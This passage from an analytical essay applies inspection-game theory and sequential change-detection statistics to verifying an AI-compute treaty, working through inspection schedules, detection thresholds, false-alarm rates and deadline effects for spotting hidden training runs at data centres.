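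*A Generalization of Diamond's Inspection Model* (Krieger, 2011) adds both errors to the model with hidden visits. For one visit and the same values as in the 5% row, false alarms bring the latest possible date forward by about four days. More importantly, to calculate its schedule, the inspector now has to know how much a false alarm would hurt the state compared with what the state gains from cheating, as well as the technical quantities. Nobody seems to have found a general solution with false alarms for two or more hidden visits.

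More is known about the case of two visits that the state can see. In *Unannounced interim inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) compare an inspector that fixes both dates at the start of the year with one that decides as the year goes on. In both cases, the state can decide after each visit whether to start cheating. The inspector's best strategy and both sides' payoffs are the same in the two cases, even with false alarms, and only the state's strategy differs. In this model, an agency that has to plan its travel a year ahead therefore does no worse than one that can decide later.

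### When only timely detection counts

A four-month delay in detection may be harmless if breakout takes a year and disastrous if it takes three months. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) therefore count a violation as detected only if the inspector finds it within a critical period. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, this approach comes from the conversion times that the IAEA set for nuclear material. The running example uses the same kind of scoring.

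The best schedule can then be quite different. Suppose the critical period is three months, and the inspector has one hidden visit and a thorough inspection at the end of the year, both error-free. If the visit is always in the middle of the year, a state that starts in January has passed the critical period by then. Diamond's schedule also fails, because the visit never comes after month 7.6, so a violation that starts in month 8 always goes undetected for about four months.

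A better plan is to visit at the end of March, June or September, each with probability 1/3. A violation that starts in any of the first three quarters then has a 1/3 chance of being detected in time, and the final inspection covers the fourth. No plan can guarantee more, because the state could start at random in early January, April or July, and a single visit would catch at most one of these violations in time. With the earlier payoffs of +1 for an undetected violation and −2 for a detected one, a 1/3 chance is just enough to deter the state.

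This works only if the state cannot see the visit. A state that sees the inspectors in March knows that it can start in April without timely detection. When visits are visible, the situation is Dresher's game with three periods, and the state's average gain is 0.4 by von Stengel's formulas. The inspector would save its visit for September with probability 3/5.

The inspector can remove this advantage by drawing lots separately each quarter, with a 1/3 chance of a visit each time. That still averages one visit a year, but the state can no longer infer anything about June from a visit in March, so its expected gain from cheating falls back to zero. The inspector's workload becomes irregular, with no visits in about 30% of years and three in about 4%. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could use a public random device to set an overall frequency of inspections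 instead of a fixed number. The inspector would have to be bound by the draws, for the reasons given in the last section. If each visit missed 47% of violations, the inspector would need nearly two visits a year on average, even ignoring false alarms.

### Data centres and satellites

The models differ in what the state can see and whether it can react.

| Model | Successful detection | State sees the visits | State can change its plan |
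| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dresher and von Stengel | A visit in the same period | Yes | Yes, each period |
| Diamond | The sooner the better | No | No |
| *Playing for Time* | The sooner the better | Yes | Yes, after each visit |
| Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus | Within the critical period | No | No |

The last two columns are closely linked. A state that cannot see the visits learns nothing that would change its plan, and Avenhaus notes that it is formally in the same position as a state that committed to a plan in advance.

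Inspections inside a data centre fit the models with visible visits, because the staff have to let the inspectors in and an operator can start a forbidden training run soon after they leave. If tamper-proof logs show what the chips have done since the last visit, inspectors can find violations that began earlier, as in *Playing for Time*, and evenly spaced visits work well. Without such logs, inspectors may see only what is running that day, which is closer to Dresher's game. The inspector should then randomise its visits and avoid letting the state know that it has used the last one. Even Dresher's game may overstate the chance of detection, because an operator could pause the run while the inspectors wait at the gate.

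By contrast, a state building a secret data centre cannot easily start and abandon construction in response to each visit elsewhere. A model in which the state commits to a plan may therefore be a reasonable approximation, even if the state sees every inspector.

Avenhaus and Krieger give remote surveillance as an example of inspections that the state cannot observe. This fits satellites if the state doesn't know which sites they photograph on each pass. But a state can calculate when a known satellite will pass overhead and assume that every pass produces a picture. It could then move chips or shut down visible cooling equipment before each pass. Predictable orbits are less of a problem for detecting new data centres than for monitoring activity at existing ones, because a large building takes too long to put up between passes.

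## Testing evidence as it accumulates

In the running example, the inspector has so far judged twelve months of readings all at once. But the readings arrive one by one, and after five months of alarming readings the inspector may not need the other seven. A stopping rule determines whether to respond or keep observing after each new reading.

The theory of such rules began with a problem that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced as analysts at Columbia University during the Second World War. The problem led the statistician Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, according to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman. Wald set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

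### Wald's two boundaries

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector keeps a running total. It starts at zero, and each month the inspector adds the natural logarithm of the new reading's likelihood ratio, which in the running example is 0.5x − 0.125. A reading of 2 adds 0.875, and a reading of 0 subtracts 0.125. The inspector responds if the total reaches an upper boundary, clears the state if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits another month. The boundaries are

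upper = ln[(1 − β) / α]

lower = ln[β / (1 − α)]

The upper formula follows from the likelihood ratio. Any series of readings that ends at the upper boundary is e^upper times as probable under a violation as under compliance. Adding up the probabilities of all such series gives 1 − β = e^upper × α, which rearranges to the formula. The same argument gives the lower boundary. The last reading usually takes the total a little past the boundary, so the true error rates are slightly lower than planned and the test is slightly longer. The figures below do not include this effect.

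For error rates of 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94, so an alarm means the likelihood ratio has reached 19. An inspector with a 5% prior would then be 50% sure of a violation.

The total rises by 0.125 a month on average if the state cheats and falls by 0.125 if it complies. By a result of Wald's, the expected duration is the average final total divided by the average monthly step. For a cheating state,

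expected months = [(1 − β) × upper + β × lower] / 0.125

This gives an average of about 21 months for a violating state and, by symmetry, for a complying one. A test of fixed length would need about 43 readings for the same error rates. Stopping early therefore halves the time, but 21 months is still nine months longer than the response window of 12 months. With the IAEA's usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% detection, the average is 16 months for a complying state and 19 for a violating one, compared with 35 for a fixed test.

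The test's duration varies a lot. With 5% error rates, half of all tests end within 17 months, but 9% take longer than the 43 months the fixed test takes. If the state is cheating, by month 12 the inspector has responded in 30% of cases, wrongly cleared the state in 2%, and is still undecided in 68%.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test with error rates no higher than these needs at least as many observations on average, whether the state complies or commits a full violation. The theorem covers only those two cases. Suppose a state raises its average reading by 0.25, half as much as a full violation would, perhaps because of the permitted but irregular experiments discussed earlier. The total then has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test lasts 35 months on average and ends in an alarm half the time.

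### Putting a price on each observation

Wald's inspector has to choose its error rates first, whereas *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) starts from the costs of observing and of acting wrongly. At every stage, the decision-maker can either stop and act or take another observation. The paper gives explicit solutions for two possible actions and a constant cost per observation.

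The best rule is to keep observing while the posterior probability of a violation lies between two values. These values don't change over time because the supply of readings is unlimited, so an inspector who is 30% sure of a violation faces the same choice in month 3 as in month 30.

The table shows the two values for the running example, where the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, assuming that evidence arrives continuously.

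| Price of a month's observation | Clear the state below | Respond above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 17% |

As the cost of observation rises, both values approach 10%, the threshold from the cost-ratio rule. At a cost of 0.1, an inspector with a 5% prior would take no readings. At 0.01, it would watch a complying state for 13 months on average and a cheating one for 29. It would respond to 82% of violations and 0.7% of complying states.

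This approach and Wald's lead to the same kind of test, since a fixed posterior corresponds to a fixed likelihood ratio once the prior is given. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, explain that their optimality proof relied on a property of these Bayesian solutions. But a constant penalty per month poorly describes a violation that becomes irreversible on a certain date, so the next section replaces the penalty with a deadline.

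### When the violation can begin at any time

A state may comply for two years and then start to cheat. By then, Wald's total has fallen by 3 on average, and the inspector may already have cleared the state and stopped watching. If the inspector is still watching, the first two years of cheating only bring the total back to where it started.

Walter Shewhart's control chart, an old method from factory quality control, uses only the latest measurement. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that it can be unacceptably slow to reveal small changes. In the running example, limiting false alarms to one in ten years would mean responding only to readings above 2.4. Under a violation, only 3% of readings are that high, so the average delay would be 34 months.

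In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which uses Wald's running total but never lets it fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + 0.5x − 0.125)

The inspector responds when the total reaches a threshold h. For example, readings of 0.4, −1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 give totals of 0.075, 0, 0.475 and 1.1. The state can no longer build up credit through months of good behaviour and use it up by cheating later.

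There is no lower boundary, so monitoring continues until an alarm, and noise alone will eventually cause one. The inspector therefore can't use α, the probability of a false alarm, and sets the average time between false alarms instead. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the risk of becoming "trigger-happy" when trying to detect a change quickly.

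Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, derives exact formulas for readings that arrive continuously and follow Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. For the running example, they become

months between false alarms = (e^h − h − 1) / 0.125

months of delay = (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.125

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Average delay |
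| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 years | 1.9 | 8 months |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 12 months |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 16 months |
| 20 years | 3.5 | 21 months |

With one false alarm every ten years, the 16-month delay is too long for the response window, and the inspector catches only about 44% of violations in time. When the inspector knew the starting date, it could catch 67% with a similar false alarm rate of about 10% a year. Better sensors help more than a lower threshold. Halving the noise would cut the delay to about 6 months without more false alarms.

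These delays assume that the total is zero when the cheating starts, which is the worst case for the inspector. If the total is 1, the delay with the ten-year threshold is 13 months. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged rules by their average delay under the worst possible starting date and earlier readings. He showed that Page's rule comes close to the shortest such delay when false alarms are rare. In 1986 Moustakides proved that no rule does better at any given rate of false alarms, if the readings are independent and the inspector knows both distributions.

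### A prior for the starting date

Some years before Lorden, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found a Bayesian solution. Suppose a complying state starts to cheat in any month with probability ρ, and let p be the posterior probability that it has already started. Each month, the inspector first raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a violation that has just begun, and then multiplies the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. The inspector responds when p reaches a fixed level.

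If 5% of complying states start to cheat each year, ρ is about 0.43% a month. An inspector with a posterior of 10% first raises it to 10.4%. A reading of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which brings the posterior to 22%.

For a given probability of responding before any cheating has begun, this rule has the shortest average delay. Unlike α, it also limits the share of responses made against a state that has not yet cheated. *Quickest Change Detection* shows that if the inspector responds only at a posterior of 90% or more, that share is at most 10%.

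That guarantee depends on ρ, and Tsebelis's objection applies to it, because a state chooses when to cheat and may choose differently once it knows the rule. The date it chooses may also depend on the readings. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) points out that Shiryaev's approach assumes no such dependence, whereas Lorden's allows for it. Moustakides considers Lorden's criterion more suitable for most problems, although it looks more pessimistic.

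A data centre operator who can see the meters could wait until Page's total is zero before starting a violation. The inspector's average delay would then be the full 16 months but no longer, so Page's rule limits the average delay that a well-timed start can cause. The rule does not guarantee this limit if the state also varies the size of its violation, which a later section discusses.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the inspector stops

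Inspectors don't always follow a stopping rule set in advance. A minister may ask for a verdict in month 7, or analysts may ask for two more months because the readings look suspicious. This can make an ordinary test produce more false alarms than it was designed to allow. An inspector that repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month for a year, and responds the first time the result is significant, will accuse about 18% of complying states. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this practice to p-hacking, which is reanalysing data until a result looks significant.

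The inspector can avoid this problem by using the likelihood ratio itself. If the state complies, each new reading multiplies the ratio by a number whose average is 1, so the ratio's expected value stays at 1. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An inspector that responds only when the ratio reaches 20 will accuse at most 5% of complying states, no matter how long it watches or when it stops.

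The ratio is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against compliance each month at odds that are fair if the state complies. If that wealth reaches 20, either the state has violated the treaty or the gambler has been unusually lucky. The general term for such a measure of evidence is "e-value". An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the state complies.

The guarantee makes the test slower in the short run. In the running example, only 29% of violations bring the ratio to 20 within twelve months, while a fixed test at 5% catches 53%. This comparison slightly favors the fixed test, because only 1.4% of complying states reach 20 in the first year, and the rest of the 5% covers later years. When the starting date is unknown, an inspector using Page's rule would also have to accept an average delay of about 38 months to keep the chance of any false alarm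 over ten years to 5%.

The likelihood ratio requires a known distribution, but other e-values do not. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, developed one to monitor machine-learning systems after deployment. Their method needs a loss z that always lies between 0 and 1, and a limit ε on its expected value given everything observed so far. Each new observation multiplies the wealth by

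1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier observations. The user raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

An inspector could let z be the share of a data centre's chip-hours that it cannot account for. If the agreement sets ε at 5% and the inspector bets with λ = 5, a month with 15% unaccounted for multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a month with 2% multiplies it by 0.85. Eight consecutive months at 15% would push the wealth past 20. The inspector wouldn't need to know how honest data centres' figures vary around their average, as long as the expected share stays within the limit each month. A long heat wave could break that condition, because after one bad month the inspector would expect another, so the limit should leave some margin.

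Gauthier and colleagues apply e-values to repeated games to test whether players keep to an equilibrium. For every player and every alternative action, the researchers bet that the alternative would have given the player a higher payoff. Since they don't know how much a player might gain by deviating, they average over bets of different sizes. Because they run m tests at once, they raise the threshold from 1/α to m/α.

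An inspector with twenty data centres to watch would have the same problem. At an α of 5% across all of them, the likelihood ratio at any one site would have to reach 400 instead of 20, and at 0.125 a month the extra evidence would take another 24 months. This correction is valid even if the readings at different sites are correlated. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a less strict procedure that limits the share of alarms that are false.

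### Correlated sources and misjudged noise

Most of the results above assume independent readings with known distributions, but an inspector is unlikely to know exactly how a violation would look. Xu and Zhang (2025) note in *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* that Page's rule is then no longer optimal and may react slowly. Its false-alarm rate is unaffected, because that depends only on how the readings behave when the state complies.

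Mistakes about the behaviour of a complying state are more dangerous. The next table shows how three tests perform in the running example if the inspector relies on false assumptions. The two rows on pairs of sources assume that the inspector gets two readings a month and treats them as independent. The figures for the sequential tests are approximate.

| What is true of a complying state | False alarms, twelve-month test set at 5% | False alarms, Wald's test set at 5% | Months between false alarms, Page's rule set at 120 |
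| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions correct | 5% | 5% | 120 |
| Noise 20% higher than assumed | 9% | 11% | 54 |
| Noise 50% higher | 14% | 21% | 25 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between successive months | 9% | 12% | 50 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between successive months | 16% | 27% | 16 |
| Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 | 9% | 12% | 43 |
| One source counted twice | 12% | 19% | 25 |
| Meter always reads 0.25 too high | 22% | 50% | 35 |

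If the noise is 20% higher than the inspector thinks, false alarms under Page's rule become more than twice as frequent. Underestimating the noise affects the sequential tests more than the fixed one because the inspector responds as soon as the total crosses a boundary, and extra noise gives the total many more chances to cross.

Counting one source twice may be the easiest mistake to make with intelligence reports. Two agencies may both report a hidden data centre while relying on the same satellite image or defector. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then overstate the evidence. Averaging them is safer because the average of two e-values is also an e-value, however closely the reports are related. If one report gives a ratio of 10 and the other 30, the average is 20, whereas the product is 300. If the reports are independent, averaging gives up a lot of evidence.

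Dependence between readings is less of a problem when the inspector understands it, because the inspector can then calculate the likelihood ratio of each reading given the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both Page's and Shiryaev's rules then remain close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Anytime validity does not protect against a wrong model. If the noise were 50% higher than assumed, the likelihood ratio would reach 20 for about 26% of complying states instead of 5%. The method of Timans and colleagues avoids this error because it assumes nothing about the noise, but it would also give wrong results if the meter always read too high.

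The inspector could measure the noise during a trial period, but a year would be too short. Twelve monthly readings would leave the estimate of the noise uncertain by about 20%, enough to double the false alarms. They would also leave the normal level uncertain by 0.29, which is more than half the size of the violation the inspector is looking for. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.05 would take 400 readings, which the inspector could only get by pooling data from many similar sites. The state would also have to comply during the trial, or the inspector would mistake cheating for the normal level.

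Otherwise the inspector can raise its threshold to allow for error. To have one false alarm in ten years even if the noise is 20% higher than assumed, it would have to raise h from 2.9 to 3.8. If the noise then turns out to be no higher than assumed, the average delay is 23 months instead of 16.

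## How a deadline changes the threshold

An inspector who can take unlimited readings should use the same threshold every month. In the running example, the window closes after twelve readings, so the threshold should depend on the month. The inspector can still learn from nine more readings in month 3 but has none left after the reading in month 12.

Analysts solve problems of this kind by backward induction. They start with the last date on which a response can still work, when the choice is simple, and go back one month at a time. At each date they compare responding now with waiting, assuming that the inspector will choose the better option at every later date.

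### Two dates worked by hand

Suppose the inspector can respond now, or take one more reading and decide at the deadline a month later. For simplicity, the reading is either positive or negative. It is positive with probability 0.7 if there is a violation and 0.3 if there is none. A false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9. If there is a violation, responding at the deadline instead of now carries a loss of 1, because the violator gains a month.

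Let q be the posterior probability of a violation. At the deadline, the inspector can learn nothing more and only compares the expected losses from responding and doing nothing. Responding has an expected loss of 1, the sum of (1 − q) for a possible false alarm and q for a possible late response. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 9q. The inspector should therefore respond if q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

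A month earlier, responding costs only 1 − q. Suppose that an inspector who waits will respond after a positive reading and do nothing after a negative one. If the state complies, this plan has a 30% chance of a false alarm. If the state cheats, there is a 70% chance of a late response at a cost of 1 and a 30% chance of a miss at a cost of 9, which makes 3.4 on average. So the expected losses are

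respond now: 1 − q

wait: 0.3(1 − q) + 3.4q

These are equal when q is 0.7/4.1, or about 17%. From there, a positive reading raises the posterior to 32% and a negative one lowers it to 8%. Those values lie on either side of 11%, so the assumed plan is the right one.

An inspector who puts the probability of a violation at 14% should therefore respond at the deadline but wait if a month remains. With a month left, the average loss is 0.86 from responding immediately and 0.73 from waiting. An inspector who responds early misses a reading that might have cleared the state.

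The same steps give the thresholds for earlier months. If each further month of delay also adds a loss of 1 when there is a violation, the threshold is 19.5% with two months left, 18.8% with three and 19.5% with four. The threshold hardly changes until the last two months, and more than half of the fall comes in the final month.

The threshold a month before the deadline depends on how informative the next reading is. If the reading were positive with probability 0.9 under a violation and 0.1 under compliance, the threshold would be 33%. If the reading were uninformative, the threshold would be 10%.

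This matters when the best evidence comes late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) study when to raise an alarm about a dialogue or an AI agent's task that seems to be failing. They had three language models rate every turn in failed cases from five benchmarks. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. If evidence of a hidden training run follows a similar pattern, an inspector should require strong evidence before responding in the early months, since the readings that could change its mind are still to come.

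### If delay costs nothing

In the running example as first defined, a response in month 12 is as good as one in month 2, so responding early is never strictly better than waiting. An inspector who waits can still respond in month 12, or decide not to if the later readings are low.

Without the cost of delay, the threshold at the deadline in the two-date case becomes 10%, as in the cost-ratio rule. A month earlier, waiting is better than acting at any posterior between 10% and about 21%. Above that, acting and waiting are equally good, because even a negative reading would leave the posterior above 10%. This tie does not occur with normally distributed readings, since a low enough reading could always reverse the decision.

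Waiting can reduce the expected loss substantially. Suppose that after six months of the running example the posterior is 30%, three times the threshold. Responding at once has an expected loss of 0.70, while waiting for the other six readings and then applying the 10% threshold has an expected loss of 0.60. But this advantage disappears if answering a violation six months later adds more than about 0.35 to the loss, which is small compared with the loss of 9 for a miss.

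If waiting does no harm, the inspector does nothing for eleven months, whatever the readings, and applies the 10% threshold in the twelfth. The threshold falls gradually only if delay does harm or the deadline is uncertain.

Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, reach a similar result for tests that remain valid whenever the inspector stops. They assign a value to each possible alarm date and look for the betting strategy with the highest expected value. If all alarms up to a deadline have the same value and later ones have none, the best strategy amounts to a Neyman–Pearson test of fixed length.

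In the running example, the inspector's wealth under this strategy is the chance that a complying state will fail the twelve-month test, given the readings so far, divided by 5%. If the first six readings add up to 3, as expected from a violation, that chance is 13.5% and the wealth is 2.7. The wealth can reach 20 only when failure is certain, which never happens before month 12 if the readings are normally distributed. At month 12, the inspector catches 53% of violations. The plain likelihood ratio catches about 23% if the inspector checks it once a month, or 29% if evidence arrives continuously. But if the state passes the test, the wealth falls to zero and stays there, whatever evidence arrives later. The likelihood ratio has no fixed end point, so it is safer if the deadline is in doubt.

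### Random deadlines

An inspector will rarely know the breakout time to the month. Suppose that in the two-date case delay itself causes no loss, but a violation has a one-in-nine chance of becoming irreversible before the second date, and the inspector cannot see whether it has. A one-in-nine chance of losing 9 is an expected loss of 1, so the thresholds are again 17% and 11%. The uncertain deadline affects this inspector's decision in the same way as a loss from delay.

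Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, solve a more general problem from research on how people and animals make quick decisions. An observer must choose between two hypotheses. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice, c for each unit of time, and d for running past the deadline, whichever hypothesis is true. The observer knows the probability distribution of the deadline and notices as soon as it passes.

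When the observer faces a deadline, the range of probabilities in which it should keep looking can only narrow over time. This is because, at any given level of belief, a later observation is as informative as an earlier one, but the observer is more likely to run out of time while making it. If the deadline has a latest possible date, the range closes before then, and the observer should decide no matter how likely it thinks a violation is.

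That argument requires that the chance of the deadline arriving in the next month, given that it has not yet arrived, never falls over time. The normal, gamma and uniform distributions all satisfy this condition. The exponential distribution only just satisfies it, because that chance stays constant. The observer's problem therefore never changes, and the thresholds stay flat.

The condition fails when the distribution has two peaks. For example, a violator might need 4 months if it had stolen a rival's model to build on and 14 months if it had to start from scratch. If the inspector could tell that month 4 had passed without a breakout, it would have less reason to hurry, and the inspector's threshold could rise again.

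Frazier and Yu also calculated thresholds for deadlines that arrive after 40 observations on average. The less certain the deadline, the earlier the thresholds start to fall. A larger penalty for overrunning also makes them fall earlier, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. In this model, multiplying the penalty by 500 brings forward the date by which the observer must decide, but does not make it decide at once. Frazier and Yu mention in passing that a higher penalty for time makes the observer more cautious, but their simulations show the opposite, as one would expect.

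The theorem requires d, the penalty for missing the deadline, to be at least 0.5. If the penalty were smaller, an undecided observer might prefer to let time run out, and the range of beliefs at which the observer keeps waiting could widen as the deadline approaches. An inspector is partly in that position, because passing the deadline does harm only if the state is violating the treaty. The proof therefore does not apply to a treaty without changes.

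Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved the problem of deciding which of two trends lies behind a noisy signal when evidence arrives continuously and the deadline is fixed. Waiting adds to the observer's losses, and the observer has to decide by the deadline. Two curved thresholds, one for each trend, approach each other and meet at the deadline, at the probability given by the cost-ratio rule. The curves have no simple formula, so an analyst has to compute them numerically. When the trend may begin at an unknown time, the observer needs only one curve, as they show in *The Wiener Disorder Problem with Finite Horizon*.

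Thresholds can also fall without any deadline. *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* (Ekström and Vaicenavicius, 2015) examines an observer who is trying to determine only whether a trend is positive or negative, without knowing how strong it is, and who incurs a constant penalty per unit of time. The longer the observer has watched, the less a new observation changes a given belief. Since the penalty stays the same, the range of beliefs in which continuing is worthwhile shrinks. An inspector who does not know how large a violation would be is in a similar situation.

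### When late responses achieve less

A later response also prevents less damage, which moves the threshold in the opposite direction. In the two-date case, this loss from delay makes waiting less attractive, which lowers the threshold a month before the deadline. But it also raises the threshold at the deadline, because a response then prevents less damage. The next table varies only the loss from delay.

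| Cost of responding at the deadline instead of a month earlier | Threshold a month before | Threshold at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| 4.5 | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 25.0% |

The two thresholds cross when the loss from delay is about 2.6, or 29% of the loss from a miss. If waiting a month loses more than that, the inspector should respond early on weaker evidence than it would require at the deadline. In the last row, a response at the deadline saves only 3, which hardly justifies the risk of punishing an innocent state.

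*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) analyses this tension in continuous time. An observer can claim a reward that may be good or bad, and must judge which from a noisy signal before the reward disappears. Good rewards tend to disappear sooner. The paper gives the example of a firm interviewing a job applicant, where a strong applicant is likely to accept another offer sooner than a weak one.

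For an inspector, claiming the reward means responding. Let B(t) be the expected damage that a response at time t can still prevent. Responding is better than doing nothing only if the posterior odds of a violation exceed C_FA / B(t), and this break-even level rises as B(t) shrinks. The inspector's actual threshold is above the break-even level as long as there is more to learn. Campbell and colleagues warn that their general assumptions don't guarantee that the threshold moves in only one direction, or even that it changes without jumps.

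One case has an explicit answer. Suppose the running example has no fixed last date, but each month an ongoing violation has a 10% chance of becoming irreversible. B(t) then starts at 9 and falls by 10% a month. If evidence arrives continuously, the inspector should respond when

posterior odds × B(t) / C_FA > 1 + 0.125 / r

Here r is the rate at which B(t) decays, about 0.105 a month, and 0.125 is the average monthly rise in the log-likelihood ratio when there is a violation. The right-hand side is about 2.2.

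| Month | Damage a response can still prevent | Break-even probability | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 17% | 31% |
| 12 | 2.5 | 28% | 46% |

The threshold more than doubles in a year, the opposite of what Frazier and Yu found. This is partly because the table gives the probability that the state has cheated at all, including violations that have become irreversible. At the threshold, the odds of a violation that the inspector can still stop, relative to compliance, are about 0.24 in every month, as one would expect when the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any month.

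A window that closes faster lowers the starting threshold. The threshold is 15% when the window has a 20% chance of closing each month, and 28% when the chance is 5%. So two inspectors with the same costs and sensors could reasonably start with thresholds that differ by nearly a factor of two, only because one expects the violator to move faster.

Correct decisions can also come late in medical trials. Leifer and Slud (2002) design trials in which they assign a larger loss to a correct decision the later it comes, and they let the time until the next look at the data depend on the results so far. An inspector who pays for site visits could likewise visit sooner after a suspicious reading.

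### A window that starts on an unknown date

If a state can start cheating at any time, the inspector cannot treat month 12 as a fixed deadline, because any month could be the first of a violation or the last in which a response would work.

Page's rule allows for an unknown starting date and keeps the average delay short. But the average is a poor guide here, because a delay of 13 months is no better than one of 30. Statisticians call the problem of raising an alarm within a fixed time transient change detection. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov studied it in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012). *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) uses a version for satellite navigation in which any alarm after the permitted delay counts as a miss. It also limits the chance of a false alarm in any period of a given length, instead of using the average time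 between false alarms.

According to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), aviation standards for landing and other critical phases of flight set a time limit for giving an alert and maximum acceptable probabilities of a missed detection and a false alarm. A treaty could define its monitoring standard in the same three terms, which governments would find easier to discuss than a likelihood ratio.

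For a very short window, the best test uses only the latest reading. Moustakides proved that if an alarm counts only on the first reading after the violation begins, no rule does better than Shewhart's control chart. The earlier readings date from before the violation, so they contain no information about it. Pollak and Krieger also studied this case in *Shewhart Revisited* (2013).

The table compares the two rules in the running example, each set to give one false alarm in ten years. Its figures are for the case where Page's total is zero when the cheating starts.

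| Response window | Violations caught by Shewhart's chart | Violations caught by Page's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3% | Almost none |
| 3 months | 8% | Under 2% |
| 12 months | 30% | 44% |

Neither rule works well against a violation that succeeds within three months. Even the best possible test for a one-month window catches only 3% of violations, so for violations this fast, an inspector needs better sensors more than a better rule.

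*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) covers the windows in between, looking for the rule most likely to raise an alarm inside the window, given no false alarm before the violation begins. The best rule uses only the most recent readings, as many as fit in the window. Each month it adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date of the violation for which an alarm now would still be in time.

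With a three-month window, for example, the violation could have started this month, last month or the month before. If the last three readings had likelihood ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 2.4, the sum is

2.4 + (2.4 × 1.2) + (2.4 × 1.2 × 1.5) = 9.6

The level at which this sum triggers an alarm depends on the recent readings, because some of the evidence will still count next month and some will drop out of the window. As in the two-date case, the inspector compares raising an alarm now with the prospects of waiting, but there is no final date to work back from.

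Tajer and Heydari show that a fixed threshold is close to the best possible, even for the least favourable starting date, once false alarms are rare and the window is long enough. The window must be longer than the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average evidence in one reading. In the running example that is ln(120)/0.125, or about 38 months, so a 12-month window is much too short for the result to apply. Halving the noise would reduce this to about 10 months. The theory also assumes the inspector knows both distributions exactly and the readings are independent.

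### Whether people lower their thresholds

Governments do not compute thresholds by backward induction, but people may still lower their standard of evidence as time runs out. Psychologists have studied this mostly with simple tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the standard account, people collect evidence until it reaches a fixed level. In a rival account, that level falls as time passes, or a growing sense of urgency has the same effect.

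*Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) compared fixed and falling thresholds on data from several experiments with humans and other primates. Fixed thresholds generally described the human data better, and the support for falling thresholds came mainly from monkeys. In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) pointed out that many studies reporting growing impatience had not tested it against the simpler fixed-threshold model, or had not varied the rewards.

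Other findings favour falling thresholds, at least under some conditions. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* lists several reanalyses of earlier experiments that support falling thresholds. The review *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes recordings from monkeys' brains that show activity building up regardless of the evidence, and faster under time pressure. In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, people turned over cards to find out which of two colours was more common. In the model that best fitted their choices, the threshold fell as they turned over more cards, and it fell later for people with stronger compulsive tendencies.

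People seem able to accept weaker evidence when delay is penalized, but they don't do so reliably, and they differ in when they start. A single person or animal made each of these decisions, in seconds or minutes. A cabinet that weighs an accusation over a year may behave differently. It may even demand stronger evidence as time passes, if ministers who declined to act on some evidence in March find it awkward to act on similar evidence in October.

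An agency that wants its threshold to fall as the deadline approaches should therefore write down the threshold for each date before any suspicion arises. In the two-date case, an inspector who sees a 15% chance of a violation at the deadline should respond, with an expected loss of 1. If the inspector still uses the 17% threshold that was right a month earlier, they will do nothing, and the expected loss will be 1.35.

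## Fast and slow violations

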